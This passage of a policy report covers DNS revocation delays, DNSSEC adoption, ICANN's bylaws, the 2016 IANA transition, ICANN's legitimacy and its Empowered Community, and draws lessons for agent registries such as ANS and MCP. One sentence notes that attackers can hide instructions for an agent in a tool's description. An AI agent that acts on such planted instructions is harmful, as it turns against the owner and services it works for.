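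The removal spreads slowly. In a simple model, busy resolvers fetch the entry again as soon as their copy expires, and their last fetches before the removal were evenly spread over time. The share that still holds the entry *t* hours after the removal is then 1 − *t*/48. The table compares this share with the number of requests an agent could make in the same time at a modest rate of one per second.

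| Time since removal | Resolvers that still hold the entry | Requests by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99.8% | 300 |
| 1 hour | 97.9% | 3,600 |
| 6 hours | 87.5% | 21,600 |
| 24 hours | 50% | 86,400 |
| 48 hours | 0% | 172,800 |

Nobody would remove a whole top-level domain to stop one agent. A registrar might suspend the agent's own domain, but the delays would be similar because resolvers also store the records of individual domains for as long as those records allow. ANS relies on certificates as well as DNS, and it avoids part of this delay by aiming to publish revocations within five minutes.

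Revocation within five minutes would limit a good deal of damage, but only after somebody has noticed the problem. At WorkOS, nobody spotted the intruder for five days, so quicker revocation would have made little difference.

Faster updates also have drawbacks. If resolvers could keep root entries for only five minutes, a busy resolver would have to fetch each entry up to 576 times as often, and even a ten-minute outage at the root, which barely matters today, would cut people off. Agent services that check a status list before every deal would depend on it in the same way. When they couldn't reach it, they would have to either reject every agent or accept agents that the authority may have revoked.

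A slow system also limits the harm from mistakes. If PTI and Verisign wrongly removed a domain and restored it six hours later, seven in eight of the resolvers in the example would never have lost it. A company whose agent wrongly lost its certificate would be affected within minutes. Agent registries that revoke quickly will therefore need a quick way to undo their errors.

### Security added late

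DNS dates from 1983 and DNSSEC from 2005, but DNSSEC adoption is still below 10%. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) cites this low adoption as a warning to developers of agent protocols.

DNSSEC only works if the owner of a domain signs its records and the user's resolver checks the signatures. Checking has spread further than signing. Shortly before the root key change, ICANN put the rate of checking in Africa at 53%, with Ghana near 98%, according to CircleID's *DNSSEC Validation Climbs Across Africa Ahead of Root Key Rollover*. Signing can lag badly even after a national registry has signed its own domain. Pakistan's .pk is now signed, but a scan on 11 October found that only one of 158,561 domains passed the full check, according to CircleID's *Pakistan's .Pk Is Now DNSSEC-Signed, but Only One Domain Validates*. Another 1,230 owners had signed their domains, but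 .pk lacked the records that link those signatures to its own.

This affects agents because the Silver and Gold checks in ANS rely on signed DNS records. Only one of the Pakistani domains in that scan could have supported those checks.

Bucknall and colleagues blame the slow spread partly on a collective action problem. Owners gain little from signing if few resolvers check, and resolver operators gain little from checking if few owners sign. The key change exposed another disincentive to checking, since Niiranen's router failed because it checked signatures, while people whose equipment skipped the check noticed nothing.

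Website encryption also spread slowly at first. HTTPS, the secure version of the web's main protocol, became a standard in 2000, but half of the most popular websites still did not use it by default in 2017. Bucknall and colleagues say it became widespread because the Let's Encrypt service made certificates free and easy to get, browsers began to warn people about insecure sites, and the US government required encryption on its own websites. For agents, they suggest free automated scanning of tool servers, warnings in the official software kits, and similar requirements from large customers.

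MCP already has some legacy problems of its own. In March 2025 its developers added an optional way for servers to authorise users, but one of the methods it used proved hard to implement. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study that found a flaw in 96.6% of the servers it tested. MCP's developers moved to a better method in November 2025 but kept the old one as a fallback so existing software would still work.

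In April 2026 the security firm OX Security disclosed that MCP's official kits could pass a command from a settings file to the computer's operating system without checking it. Anthropic replied that application makers were responsible for keeping those files safe. One proposed fix would have broken every existing server that started this way. Bucknall and colleagues have not measured whether MCP has already built up a serious security deficit, and they do not claim that it has. Still, these cases suggest that MCP is already hard to change.

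The backers of agent identity schemes are in a better position, since few services depend on their systems yet. They could make strong checks compulsory now and accept slower growth. If they leave the checks optional, they will later have to persuade thousands of companies to pay for a change that benefits everyone else first.

### What ICANN may not decide

The manager of a secure root could still do harm by using it to punish people for what they publish. Section 1.1(c) of ICANN's bylaws bars it from regulating "services that use the Internet's unique identifiers" (which include domain names and internet addresses) or the content of those services, except where its mission expressly allows it. ICANN can therefore require the registry for .shop to keep backups of its database, but it cannot tell an online shop what to sell.

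This limit matters because almost everyone relies on the same list. A manager with power over content could silence a website almost everywhere, so governments, companies and campaigners would have far more reason to fight for influence over ICANN.

ICANN came closer to the boundary in 2024, when it amended its standard contracts to require registries and registrars to act when they have good evidence that someone is using a domain for "DNS abuse". The contracts limit this term to malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), phishing, pharming (secretly diverting people to fake sites) and spam that delivers any of these. ICANN's proposed renewal of Verisign's contract for .com included the new duties (ICANN, 2024). The renewed contract took effect that December, according to *Verisign 8-K*, Helmuts's forum summary of Verisign's report to investors.

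ICANN can defend these duties as consistent with its bylaws. The list consists of security threats, and the registries and registrars decide what to do about each domain. The bylaws also let ICANN make and enforce contracts that serve its mission.

This defence is weaker for phishing, though. Investigators often recognise a fake bank website by what is on the page, which is hard to separate from judging content. If a registrar does nothing, ICANN's staff may have to decide whether the evidence was good enough to require action. People can also dispute what belongs on the list. A shop that takes payment and never delivers is not on it, although its customers lose money as phishing victims do. The participants at ICANN's Dublin meeting who worried about fast-moving fraud networks were, in effect, asking for the system to do more.

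Registrars can suspend a domain but cannot delete a single page from it, so acting against one fake page on a hacked website takes down the whole site. The more kinds of harm the contracts cover, the more often this will happen.

### Dyson's case for leaving conduct to registries

Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair, thinks rules for agents should come from someone other than ICANN. She has an interest in the matter because she advises the Agent Community Foundation, a bidder for .agent, though she says she does not do it for money.

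Dyson contrasts domain names with agents. Domain names are inactive text, and the system that looks them up does not produce content or take actions. Agents negotiate with people and with each other, and they change things in the outside world. They are also hard to deter, since people can copy them and they do not fear punishment. Dyson concludes that somebody has to tie each agent to a person or organisation that can suffer the consequences of its actions.

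Dyson does not expect ICANN to do this, because it largely leaves registries to decide who can register a name and how they can use it. But a registry can set stricter rules for its own domain. Those who run .edu and .gov, for example, admit only educational institutions and government bodies. In Dyson's plan, the .agent registry would require transparency and accept only owners who take responsibility for their agents. She compares it to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires public companies to have outside auditors examine their accounts. She would also require liability insurance, because an insurer that could lose money has a reason to judge risks carefully.

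The plan's advantages are that it leaves ICANN's mission alone and lets developers who dislike the rules of .agent use a .com name instead. That freedom also limits what the rules can achieve, because the owners of careless or malicious agents are the least likely to sign up. The registry would mostly certify people who were already willing to behave well, which is still useful to a customer who wants a trustworthy agent. It would restrain the others only if banks, airlines and shops refused to deal with agents from outside .agent, and then the registry would become a control point.

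Dyson's distinction between names and agents is a stronger argument against giving the job to ICANN than for giving it to a registry. An agent's name is as passive as a website's, but ICANN still faced pressure in 2024 to deal with people who misuse website names. The important distinction is between a registry that only confirms who holds a name and one that also vouches for the holder's conduct.

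ICANN might also end up indirectly supervising the conduct of agents. Dyson says that a successful Foundation would be committed to enforcing its rules. If those commitments became part of its contract, ICANN's staff would have to judge whether the registry was enforcing those rules properly. The standard contract that ICANN (2026) updated in March also requires registries to get ICANN's written approval for any registry service that it has not already approved. A new tool for checking an agent's status could fall under that requirement, depending on how the Foundation designed it.

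### Whether an agent registry could stay as narrow

Most agent registries have so far only kept records, though the maintainers of the official MCP registry also remove malicious entries. Registries may find it hard to remain neutral once agents cause serious losses. If an agent is draining a bank account, the victim will want somebody to stop it immediately and may not know who runs it. The registry will have a public address and a way to make other services reject the agent. It would find a refusal to use that power hard to explain, even if it had never promised to police anyone.

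Judging an agent's conduct is harder than spotting a phishing page, because anyone can visit the page, while an agent's dealings are usually recorded only by the parties involved. WorkOS, for instance, could identify the agent behind its break-in only because the researcher came forward. A registry would often have to act on one side's version of events, and a company could use false complaints to get a competitor's agent suspended.

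Even with complete records, the registry would have to decide who was to blame. An agent may do harm because its owner told it to, its developer made a mistake, or a third party tricked it. Bucknall and colleagues note that attackers can hide instructions for an agent in a tool's description. In that case, revoking the agent may prevent further harm, but it also punishes an owner who did nothing wrong.

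The registry would then have to decide how much to revoke. ANS gives each version of an agent its own name, so an authority can withdraw one faulty version without affecting the others, which is much more precise than suspending a domain. But the owner of a malicious agent could register another version, because the basic check only confirms control of the domain. To keep that owner out, the authority would have to block the whole domain or the company behind it, and would then be deciding which companies may run agents.

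One way to limit this is to have the registry record only who is responsible for an agent and whether its certificate is valid, and let insurers, auditors or the services themselves decide whether to deal with it. They could disagree, so one mistake would not exclude an agent everywhere. But each service would have to find out about a dangerous agent for itself, when even a few minutes' delay matters. If most services relied on the same insurer or auditor for convenience, that firm would acquire the power the registry had given up.

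Alternatively, the registry could accept a small policing role and write down its limits in advance. It could suspend agents for a short, fixed period on a few technical grounds, such as a stolen key or an attack in progress, and leave disputes over contracts, speech and quality to others. ANS could extend suppression, its reversible sanction, to such cases. The 2024 domain contracts show that people can agree on such a short list. By the end of 2026 those contracts had been in force for less than three years, too little time to tell whether the list will grow.

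## Where the root manager's authority comes from

A registry that puts narrow limits on its own power in writing still has to persuade people that it should keep the list. No general law requires computers to use ICANN's root zone. People follow ICANN's decisions partly because they accept its right to make them and partly because leaving would cause them too many problems, and an outsider cannot easily tell which reason matters more.

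### Three tests of legitimacy

Political scientists call this acceptance "legitimacy". *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (Jongen and Scholte, 2021) defines it as the belief that a governing body has a right to rule and uses that right appropriately. People who believe this tend to follow the rules even when they dislike a particular decision. A body without legitimacy depends more on coercion, trickery and secrecy.

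Researchers who study the European Union use three tests to judge whether a body deserves such acceptance. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf set out two of them in 1999. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people affected take part and whether those in charge respond to them. Output legitimacy depends on whether the decisions work and serve people well. Schmidt argued in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* for adding throughput legitimacy, the quality of the process that turns people's demands into decisions. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) judges that process by its accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness.

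Scharpf thought that good results could make up for low participation, and that high participation could make up for poor results. Schmidt and Wood do not think a good process can make up for either problem, although a bad process can discredit both participation and results. Agent owners would reject an agent registry that kept dropping honest agents, even if it published its reasons and heard every appeal. If the registry's staff took bribes, people would start to doubt even its good decisions.

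The tests do not specify whose acceptance counts. For the root, it could be the few organisations that deal directly with the record-keepers or the billions of people who use domain names. Much of the argument about ICANN's authority depends on which group is chosen.

### How the United States let go

Before 2016, ICANN could simply say that it had authority over the root because the US government had hired it. The government had always described this arrangement as temporary. It promised a transition to private leadership in 1998 but kept its role for another 18 years.

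Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who took part in many of the disputes, tells the story in his book *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025). In Hendrix's *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us* (2025), an interview about the book, Mueller explains that ICANN's early years were so chaotic that the US government did not trust it to operate independently. Other governments objected that one state had special power over a body meant to be independent of states, and they pressed this objection at a 2012 International Telecommunication Union conference. A few months later, Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. In his book, Mueller finds no connection between that surveillance and the US government's control of ICANN, but the scandal made the control much harder to defend.

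On 14 March 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the US Commerce Department that held the contract, announced that it intended to give up its role. NTIA asked ICANN to organise the drafting of a plan and said that the plan would need broad support. It also set four principles. The plan had to:

- support and enhance the multistakeholder model
- keep the DNS secure, stable and resilient
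- meet the needs of the customers and partners who rely on the IANA functions
- keep the internet open.

NTIA added that it would reject any plan to replace it with a government-led or intergovernmental body, which ruled out the International Telecommunication Union before drafting began.

The IANA Stewardship Transition Coordination Group, with 30 members from 13 communities, formed that July. It asked each of IANA's three groups of customers to write a plan for its own records, and combined the plans in its *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal* (2015).

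| Customers | Records they rely on | What they proposed | How they can change operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names community, made up of ICANN's own constituent groups | The root zone | A new ICANN affiliate, PTI, does the work under contract, and a customer committee monitors it | A special review can recommend a process that ends the contract |
| Five regional internet registries, which distribute internet addresses | Blocks of internet addresses | A contract with ICANN that sets service levels, with a committee from all regions to advise on performance | The registries choose a new operator |
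| The IETF | Protocol numbers | Existing agreements continue, with a service agreement that both sides update each year | The IETF chooses a new operator |

The names community made its plan conditional on reforms to ICANN, because the community could no longer turn to the US government after the handover. A separate working group of 26 appointed members and, by ICANN's count, 154 other participants wrote those reforms. The main reform was the Empowered Community, through which ICANN's constituent groups can reject budgets and remove directors. In the Internet Governance Project's *ICANN's Accountability and Transparency* (2022), people who worked on the handover describe the resulting changes as the most significant to ICANN's governance in more than two decades.

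NTIA (2016) announced in June that the two sets of proposals met its conditions. It had hired a panel of corporate governance experts, who judged the chance of a takeover by governments or companies to be "extremely remote".

### The right to change operator

The coordination group named the right to choose a new operator as the main way to hold the record-keepers to account. The US government had been able to give the IANA contract to another organisation, and now the customers could.

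If the IANA staff began to lose requests from the regional internet registries, the registries could end their contract and hire another operator. But software and engineers around the world look for the records at iana.org, and a dismissed operator that owned the address could keep publishing its own version there. The registries therefore proposed that a separate body, possibly the trust that holds the IETF's intellectual property, should own the IANA name and web address. The IETF asked everyone to acknowledge that its records were in the public domain, and asked ICANN and any later operator to work together to minimize disruption.

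The domain names community got a weaker version of the right. The regional registries and the IETF are separate organisations that can end their arrangements with ICANN, but the names community is organised within ICANN, which is PTI's parent. A manager of a country's domain who has lost confidence in PTI must first persuade ICANN's other constituent groups to begin a separation.

Even a successful separation would change only who keeps the records. ICANN would still decide which generic domains to admit, and the new operator would enter them. The threat of separation gives PTI a reason to process requests quickly and accurately, but it does little for someone who thinks ICANN has made a bad policy. None of the three communities has moved its records elsewhere in the ten years since the handover, and all three had told the coordination group they were satisfied with the service.

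### Opposition in Washington

American politicians of both parties had long praised the multistakeholder model, and the Senate and the House had passed resolutions supporting it. According to Mueller, about half of the US policy community changed its mind once the government proposed to act on it. Senator Ted Cruz and his allies argued that President Obama was handing the internet to Russia and China, which would censor it.

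Others worried about the details. One member of Congress insisted, in a statement that ICANN (2014) collected in the first days, that the contract should "under no circumstances" pass to a government. Danielle Kehl of the Open Technology Institute, a Washington policy group, told a House committee in May 2015 that a "swift and orderly" transition was key to an open internet (Kehl, 2015). Paul Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, urged the Senate to insist on a trial period before the U.S. government gave up its power permanently. He feared that authoritarian governments would gain influence, that ICANN would serve the registries whose fees support it, and that the Empowered Community would be too weak to stop either.

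In the last days of September 2016, Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas sued to stop the handover, arguing that the government was giving away public property without the consent of Congress and putting free speech online at risk. On 30 September, a federal judge in Texas refused to block it. The contract expired that night, and the handover took effect on 1 October.

*The IANA Transition at Five* (Rosenzweig 2021), by a former sceptic of the transition, compares the fears with the results. Rosenzweig found almost no evidence of undue influence by foreign governments and counted the uninterrupted running of the DNS as an important success. But he thought ICANN's leaders had become less answerable to the people meant to supervise them. By his account, the new ICANN passed the output test at a technical level but did badly on throughput. Rosenzweig discloses that he has had clients with financial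 interests in the domain name system.

### Why the handover worked

The handover needed very little technical change because the IANA staff who had done the work for years moved to PTI with their systems and procedures. NTIA had mainly checked requests that others prepared. If the US government had run the root zone itself, a new operator would have had to learn the job while the whole internet depended on it.

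Customers such as the IETF and the regional internet registries had also made their own policies for years before anybody asked them for a plan, so each could draft one through its usual procedure. The coordination group did not have to work out who represented the engineers. ICANN also had its own income from registry and registrar fees, so it did not need a government budget to survive.

There was also a deadline, since the contract was due to expire on 30 September 2015, though NTIA later extended it by a year when the drafting ran late. More importantly, NTIA could say no. For years, as Mueller recalls, ICANN had avoided real accountability by offering endless working groups and comment periods. The US government made reform a condition of independence, which ICANN's leaders wanted.

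The participants had to complete or firmly commit to some reforms before the contract ended, and they left others for later. The Empowered Community was in the first group and was created on time. The question of whether American law should continue to govern ICANN was in the second, and the people working on it gave up on a wider agreement in June 2018. The drafters had postponed that question partly because it was so difficult, so the comparison is not quite fair. Still, nobody could threaten to withhold ICANN's independence after 2016, so the remaining reformers had to rely on persuasion.

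Mueller draws an encouraging lesson for AI. According to Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*, Mueller's book gives the ICANN story a "moderately happy ending" and warns against assuming that states would govern AI better, since they may turn it into a weapon or use it for surveillance. He suggests considering multistakeholder bodies, industry self-regulation and new transnational institutions. But in the interview he concedes that private multistakeholder bodies do not seem able to impose hard rules on some digital activities, and he does not know what will.

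Charles Mok, a former Hong Kong legislator who writes on internet policy, doubts that anyone could repeat the multistakeholder experiment. He argues in *Does the Multistakeholder Model Work?* (2026) that the model came about at the right time, in the right place and with the right people. At the time, most governments barely understood the internet, today's technology giants were small or did not exist, and the United States was willing to give the system away. Governments now treat AI as a matter of industrial competition and national security.

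Mok's objection is strong for AI models, which governments already fight over. It is weaker for the systems that name and identify agents, since most politicians have probably never heard of them. The designers of agent registries may therefore have a few years in which governments pay little attention. But the companies are no longer small, and several of the largest are involved from the start, so conditions will still differ from those of the 1990s.

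### What participants think of ICANN

Jongen and Scholte measured how far people accept ICANN's authority. Between October 2018 and July 2019, they and their colleagues interviewed 467 insiders: all 30 people who had sat on the board since 2015, 132 staff and 305 members of the "community", the volunteers and lobbyists who take part in its work. They also interviewed 62 people active in internet governance but not in ICANN. Each person rated their confidence in ICANN's current workings from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high). The researchers adjusted the insiders' average rating so that the board and staff did not count for more than their share.

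Average confidence in ICANN was lower among groups further from the organisation: 3.11 for staff, 3.00 for board members, 2.45 for community members and 2.18 for the informed outsiders. The same people also rated other bodies involved in internet policy, including the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN discussion meeting that makes no binding decisions.

| Body | ICANN insiders | Informed outsiders |
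|---|---|---|
| IETF | 3.14 | 2.80 |
| Regional internet registries | 2.99 | 2.28 |
| ICANN | 2.54 | 2.18 |
| Internet Governance Forum | 2.02 | 2.52 |
| Their own national government | 1.96 | 1.58 |
| International Telecommunication Union | 1.50 | 1.71 |

Both insiders and outsiders trust ICANN more than they trust governments or the UN agency that might replace it, and its defenders can cite this in its favor. But people who work in multistakeholder bodies are likely to prefer them. The outsiders were regular attendees of the Internet Governance Forum, which helps explain the forum's high score among them.

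A second survey reached 860 leaders in politics, business, the media, research and civil society who did not work on internet policy. They came from Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States, and from international organisations. On a scale from 0 to 3 they gave ICANN 1.7, ranking it fifth out of fourteen global institutions, just ahead of the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. But 49.7% of them had no opinion or did not answer. Jongen and Scholte did not survey the general public, because they judged that too few people had heard of ICANN.

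Participants do see unfairness. For *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance* (Jongen and Scholte, 2022), the same 467 insiders said who had more influence at ICANN. The researchers converted their answers to a scale from 0 (no inequality) to 3 (the greatest possible). Fluent English speakers had the clearest advantage, at 2.21, followed by people from richer regions, at 2.18. Race (1.36), age (1.28) and gender (1.13) scored lower. Almost half of the participants gave language the maximum score.

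People who saw these inequalities almost never trusted ICANN less than others did, except when the inequality was between regions. Participants from poorer countries even tended to have slightly more confidence in ICANN than those from richer ones. Jongen and Scholte suggest that ICANN's spending on participation from neglected regions may have helped. Leaders in South Africa and the Philippines whom ICANN had not courted rated it below 1.3 out of 3.

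One explanation is that people judge ICANN mainly on other grounds. *Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN*, another article based on 467 ICANN participants, links their confidence in ICANN to many features of the organization's purpose, procedures and performance. Jongen and Scholte conclude that insiders who dislike the inequalities will probably not insist on removing them.

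The choice of sample may also explain the high confidence. It included only people who had come to at least three of nine recent meetings, so it left out anyone who came once, felt ignored and never returned, and anyone who could not afford to come. One woman told the researchers that she had stopped taking part after experiencing sexual intimidation. More than a quarter of the insiders were white men over 40 from richer countries with advanced English. Only five people were disadvantaged on all five of these counts. High confidence among those who stay is therefore weak evidence that the process treats everyone fairly.

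### Who writes the rules

Attendance lists and email archives are less flattering than the surveys. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group, counted messages on the five main mailing lists used to draft the transition plan. It found 239 participants, of whom only 98 had sent at least 20 messages, its threshold for a substantial contribution. Most were men from industry in North America and Western Europe. The Centre also found that Asia supplied 14.7% of participants, although 48.7% of internet users lived there, and that China had one active participant for some 700 million users.

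Counting emails is a crude way to measure influence. A lawyer who sends three careful messages may change a text more than a participant who sends fifty, and some people persuade others in private. But the count probably does not overstate the influence of people who were absent.

Palladino and Santaniello (2021), in *Legitimacy, Power, and Inequalities in the Multistakeholder Internet Governance*, looked instead at the people with formal seats in the drafting groups and applied the three tests to the whole handover. According to Hill's *Multistakeholder Internet Governance Still Doesn't Live Up to Its PR*, they found that US citizens held 20 of the 90 seats and that 56 of the drafters represented technical or operational interests. Others could join the discussion, but with fewer rights and under rules they had not helped to write. Palladino and Santaniello compare this arrangement to a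 club, whose members respect each other's expertise and share most of their assumptions. They argue that a club can solve technical problems well but is poorly suited to settling political ones.

Hill is a former official of the International Telecommunication Union, ICANN's long-standing rival, and now campaigns on internet governance. Even so, he agrees that ICANN and the IANA functions are doing their job.

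Palladino and Santaniello also point out that the dispute depends on whom the IANA records concern. The process was fair enough if the records mainly concern ICANN, the IETF and the address registries, which wrote and accepted the plan, but it failed if they concern all internet users.

Few people have the money and time to take part at that level. Mueller, who defends the outcome, accepts that only specialists and businesses that profit from the decisions can. Winzen, in a study of ICANN and the IETF, attributes part of the gap between countries to selection and patronage across these bodies. If that is right, catching up economically will not be enough for poorer countries to close the gap.

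### Participation without a mandate

Some critics think broader attendance would not solve the problem, because nobody has authorised ICANN to rule. The American law professors Michael Froomkin and Jonathan Weinberg made versions of this argument in 2000. Froomkin objected that making public policy through a private company let the US government avoid the procedures and constitutional limits that bind its agencies. Weinberg argued that ICANN could not acquire a public agency's legitimacy by imitating its consultations.

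The end of the contract resolved half of Froomkin's objection, since the government no longer acts through ICANN. But it also removed the only connection, however indirect, between ICANN's decisions and voters.

ICANN once tried to create an electorate, after the Commerce Department told it to set up a membership with a role in choosing the board. According to Mueller, who had campaigned for elected directors, ICANN delayed the elections and then reduced the number of seats. Voters chose outspoken critics, including the engineer Karl Auerbach and Andy Müller-Maguhn of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. The other directors kept them away from real decisions, and ICANN later abolished the elections.

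The German political scientist Jeanette Hofmann described multistakeholder governance in 2016 as a fiction that people try to put into practice. She wrote that it promises to bring together everyone affected, make up for the lack of democracy above the level of the state, and produce better results. These promises can be useful even when they aren't kept, because excluded groups can hold ICANN to them. Palladino and Santaniello worry instead that the language of inclusion makes existing power look fair.

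Lu Heng made the bluntest version of the case in *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage*, published on CircleID in July 2026. Lu runs LARUS, a company in the internet address business, so he has a stake in how much authority the address registries can claim. He distinguishes between a stakeholder, whom a decision affects, and a principal, who authorises it, and argues that attending a meeting does not make anyone a principal. ICANN's eighty-fifth public meeting had 2,195 attendees, but an average session had 47 people in the room. The fifteen-member committee that speaks for ordinary internet users can give advice but cannot represent billions of people.

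The figure of 47 is weaker evidence than Lu suggests, because ICANN runs many sessions on narrow subjects and they do not make policy by headcount. The distinction between stakeholders and principals is harder to rebut. Digital Watch's *Inclusion and legitimacy in multistakeholderism at ICANN* reports that even among surveyed participants, over 70% thought it important that ICANN give everyone a chance to take part in policy-making, but only half thought it did.

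Defenders usually reply by comparing ICANN with the alternatives. Mueller points out that governments also have problems with unequal influence and monopoly power, and that rival states cannot agree on how to run digital systems. A treaty body would give a vote to governments that do not answer to their own citizens. Mueller cites ICANN's refusal to remove Russian domains after the invasion of Ukraine as an example of neutrality that a state-run body might not have maintained.

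Another reply is that registries and registrars consent to ICANN's rules when they sign its contracts. That consent is real but limited, because a company that wants to run a generic domain has no other root to apply to, and the people who register names or click on links have no contract with ICANN.

Most of ICANN's authority therefore seems to come from its results. Scharpf's trade-off allows this, and it suits a technical service that most people never think about. But it also means ICANN could lose that authority if its root failed badly or became visibly partisan. A legislature that makes a disastrous decision keeps its right to legislate because voters chose it and can replace it, but ICANN has no electorate.

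### What a company-founded standard can claim

The companies and engineers who start agent standards begin with an authority like Jon Postel's, because they built something that works and others chose to use it. MCP has plenty of this kind of support. But Postel had no product to sell, and a founder that competes with its users has to work harder for their trust. Handing MCP to a foundation was partly a way to earn that trust.

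Users of an open standard can also leave in a way that domain owners cannot. Anyone may copy the MCP specification and continue it under another name, much as the IETF could take its records to a new operator. But a company that switched to the copy alone would gain little, because its tools would gradually stop working with everyone else's. Unlike the IETF, which can move as a body, the companies that build MCP servers have no organisation that could decide to leave on their behalf.

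How much authority a handover adds depends on who sets its terms. NTIA was independent of ICANN and could reject its plan. A company that gives away its own standard chooses the recipient, conditions and date, and even if it does so generously, nobody outside the company has to approve the result.

Large customers could take on NTIA's role. Banks and airlines, for example, might refuse to accept credentials from an agent registry until its founder had moved the registry's name, web address and signing keys to a separate owner. They could also ask for service contracts and the right to appoint another operator. They have the most bargaining power before they depend on the registry, just as ICANN's critics got most of their reforms before October 2016.

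The Agent Name Service shows what such terms would have to cover. Its planned Federation Registry would list the registration authorities that services should trust. If one company published that list and its developer kit always fetched it from the company's own address, a promise that customers could change operators would mean little. The kit would have to let customers choose another list, and somebody other than the operator would have to own the address. Customers would also need a say over the rules for admitting authorities, since in the ICANN handover the right to switch operators covered record-keeping but did not change who controlled policy.

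Such a handover could give a registry the consent of the firms that use it, but not of people who have no contract with it, such as a shopper whose money an agent spends by mistake or the owner of a small business that an agent deceives. Consumer groups could take seats on the registry's board, though ICANN's experience suggests that few would have the time or money to use them well. A legislature could give the registry a public mandate by recognising it in law, and would then have a claim to tell it what to do.

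## How decisions of the root's manager can be blocked or reversed

In 2016, the US government gave up its power to move the IANA contract, and two checks replaced it. The Empowered Community, made up of five ICANN constituent groups, can block certain board decisions and remove directors. The Independent Review Process (IRP) lets people and companies harmed by an ICANN decision ask outside arbitrators whether ICANN broke its own bylaws.

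### Five groups and their powers

Since ICANN has no members who could dismiss its board, the people who planned the handover created the Empowered Community as a separate non-profit association under California law, and gave it the formal right to appoint every director except the president. Other bodies still pick the candidates. But the right to appoint directors brings with it a right to remove them, and the association can go to court if ICANN ignores it, as BTW Media's *The Empowered Community that is not a member* explains. Its five members are:

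- the Address Supporting Organization (ASO), which represents the regional internet registries
- the Country Code Names Supporting Organization (ccNSO), for managers of national domains
- the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), for registries, registrars and others with an interest in generic domains
- the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), for ordinary internet users
- the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC).

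Drazek, Carter and colleagues, who took part in the handover, list nine powers held by the community. For example, the community can reject budgets, remove directors, inspect ICANN's records and start an independent review in its own name.

Most of ICANN's bylaws are "standard", and a change to one takes effect unless the community blocks it. Changes to the "fundamental" bylaws need the community's approval. According to ICANN's *Draft Bylaws Playbook* (2025), the fundamental bylaws cover matters such as ICANN's mission, the choice of directors and the review process itself.

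Each group can support a proposal, object to it or abstain, and silence counts as abstention.

| Decision | Groups that must support it | Objections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a change to a fundamental bylaw | 3 | 1 |
| Reject a change to a standard bylaw | 3 | 1 |
| Reject a budget or plan | 4 | 1 |
| Remove the whole board except the president | 4 | 1 |
| Approve a sale of nearly all ICANN's assets | 4 | 1 |

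The community cannot propose bylaws, negotiate contracts or decide who gets a domain.

### One petition, step by step

ALAC tried to use the blocking power in June 2026. ICANN's bylaws require regular reviews of its accountability, its handling of security and its directory of domain owners. ICANN had postponed all three, and on 3 May the board approved a new bylaw that formally paused them.

ICANN published the notice on 11 May, and opponents had 21 days to get one of the five groups to adopt a petition. ALAC filed its own petition on the last day. According to ALAC's *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026), the last accountability review reported in May 2020, and the next might not produce recommendations until September 2029. ALAC also complained that ICANN was putting the new round of domain applications, which brings in money, ahead of its duty to be reviewed.

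ALAC then had seven days to find a second group to join the petition. In *ALAC's Rejection Action Permission*, its chair, Zuck (2026), suggested to the others that "remaining in breach is better than sidestepping the bylaws in this way". The ASO asked for views on the mailing lists of all five address regions and received none in favour, according to its *Follow up notice to the RIR community* (2026). The ccNSO also declined, and the petition ended on 9 June. If a second group had joined, ICANN would have held a public forum, and the five groups would then have had 21 days to vote.

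An earlier petition failed in the same way. In June 2025 ALAC asked the community to challenge the postponement of the accountability review. The Empowered Community Administration's *Community Reconsideration Termination Notice* (2025) records that no other group had backed the petition by the 11 July deadline. The ccNSO shared ALAC's concern about the delay but wanted ICANN to rethink the reviews before starting another.

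More often, nobody petitions. For example, the period for objecting to ICANN's five-year strategic plan closed in April 2025 without a petition, according to the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2025).

The community has used its power of approval, most recently in July 2026, when four groups supported changes to fundamental bylaws and the GAC abstained. As of that month, the community had never blocked a board decision or removed a director.

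Drazek and colleagues, writing in 2022, before either petition, see this record as a success. They argue that the board knows about the powers and avoids decisions that would provoke their use, and they believe the prospect of a challenge influenced the board when it refused to let the .org contract change hands. They describe the threshold, 60% of the groups, as relatively low. That figure is right for bylaws, but rejecting a budget or recalling the board takes 80%.

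It is hard to test whether these powers deter the board, because they would go unused if the board behaved well or if the five groups rarely agreed. ALAC's petitions are some evidence that the groups rarely agree, since ICANN had missed deadlines in its own bylaws and only one group wanted to act. Even so, the ccNSO had a reason for refusing, and requiring a second group also stops a single interest from blocking the budget to extract a favour.

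### What an independent panel can decide

ICANN's Independent Review Process (IRP) handles individual disputes, such as one brought by a company that has lost a domain application. BTW Media's *IRP awards and the cost of making ICANN listen* sets out the process's rules.

Claimants must show that something ICANN did, or failed to do, harmed them directly and broke its articles of incorporation or bylaws. A rejected applicant can usually show direct harm, but someone who owns one domain and expects slightly higher prices would have more trouble. The process also excludes disputes about internet addresses, protocol numbers and the delegation of country-code domains, so a manager who wrongly lost .se could not use it.

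Three arbitrators normally hear a case, which the International Centre for Dispute Resolution (ICDR), part of the American Arbitration Association, administers. They decide for themselves whether ICANN obeyed its rules, but they cannot overrule a reasonable business judgement merely because they would have chosen differently. A finding that ICANN broke its rules is binding, and a court can enforce it. The arbitrators can also recommend that ICANN pause a decision until its board has considered the ruling. Panels have not awarded domains to claimants or cancelled ICANN's contracts with their rivals.

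ICANN usually pays for the arbitrators and the administration, while each side pays its own lawyers.

### The cases

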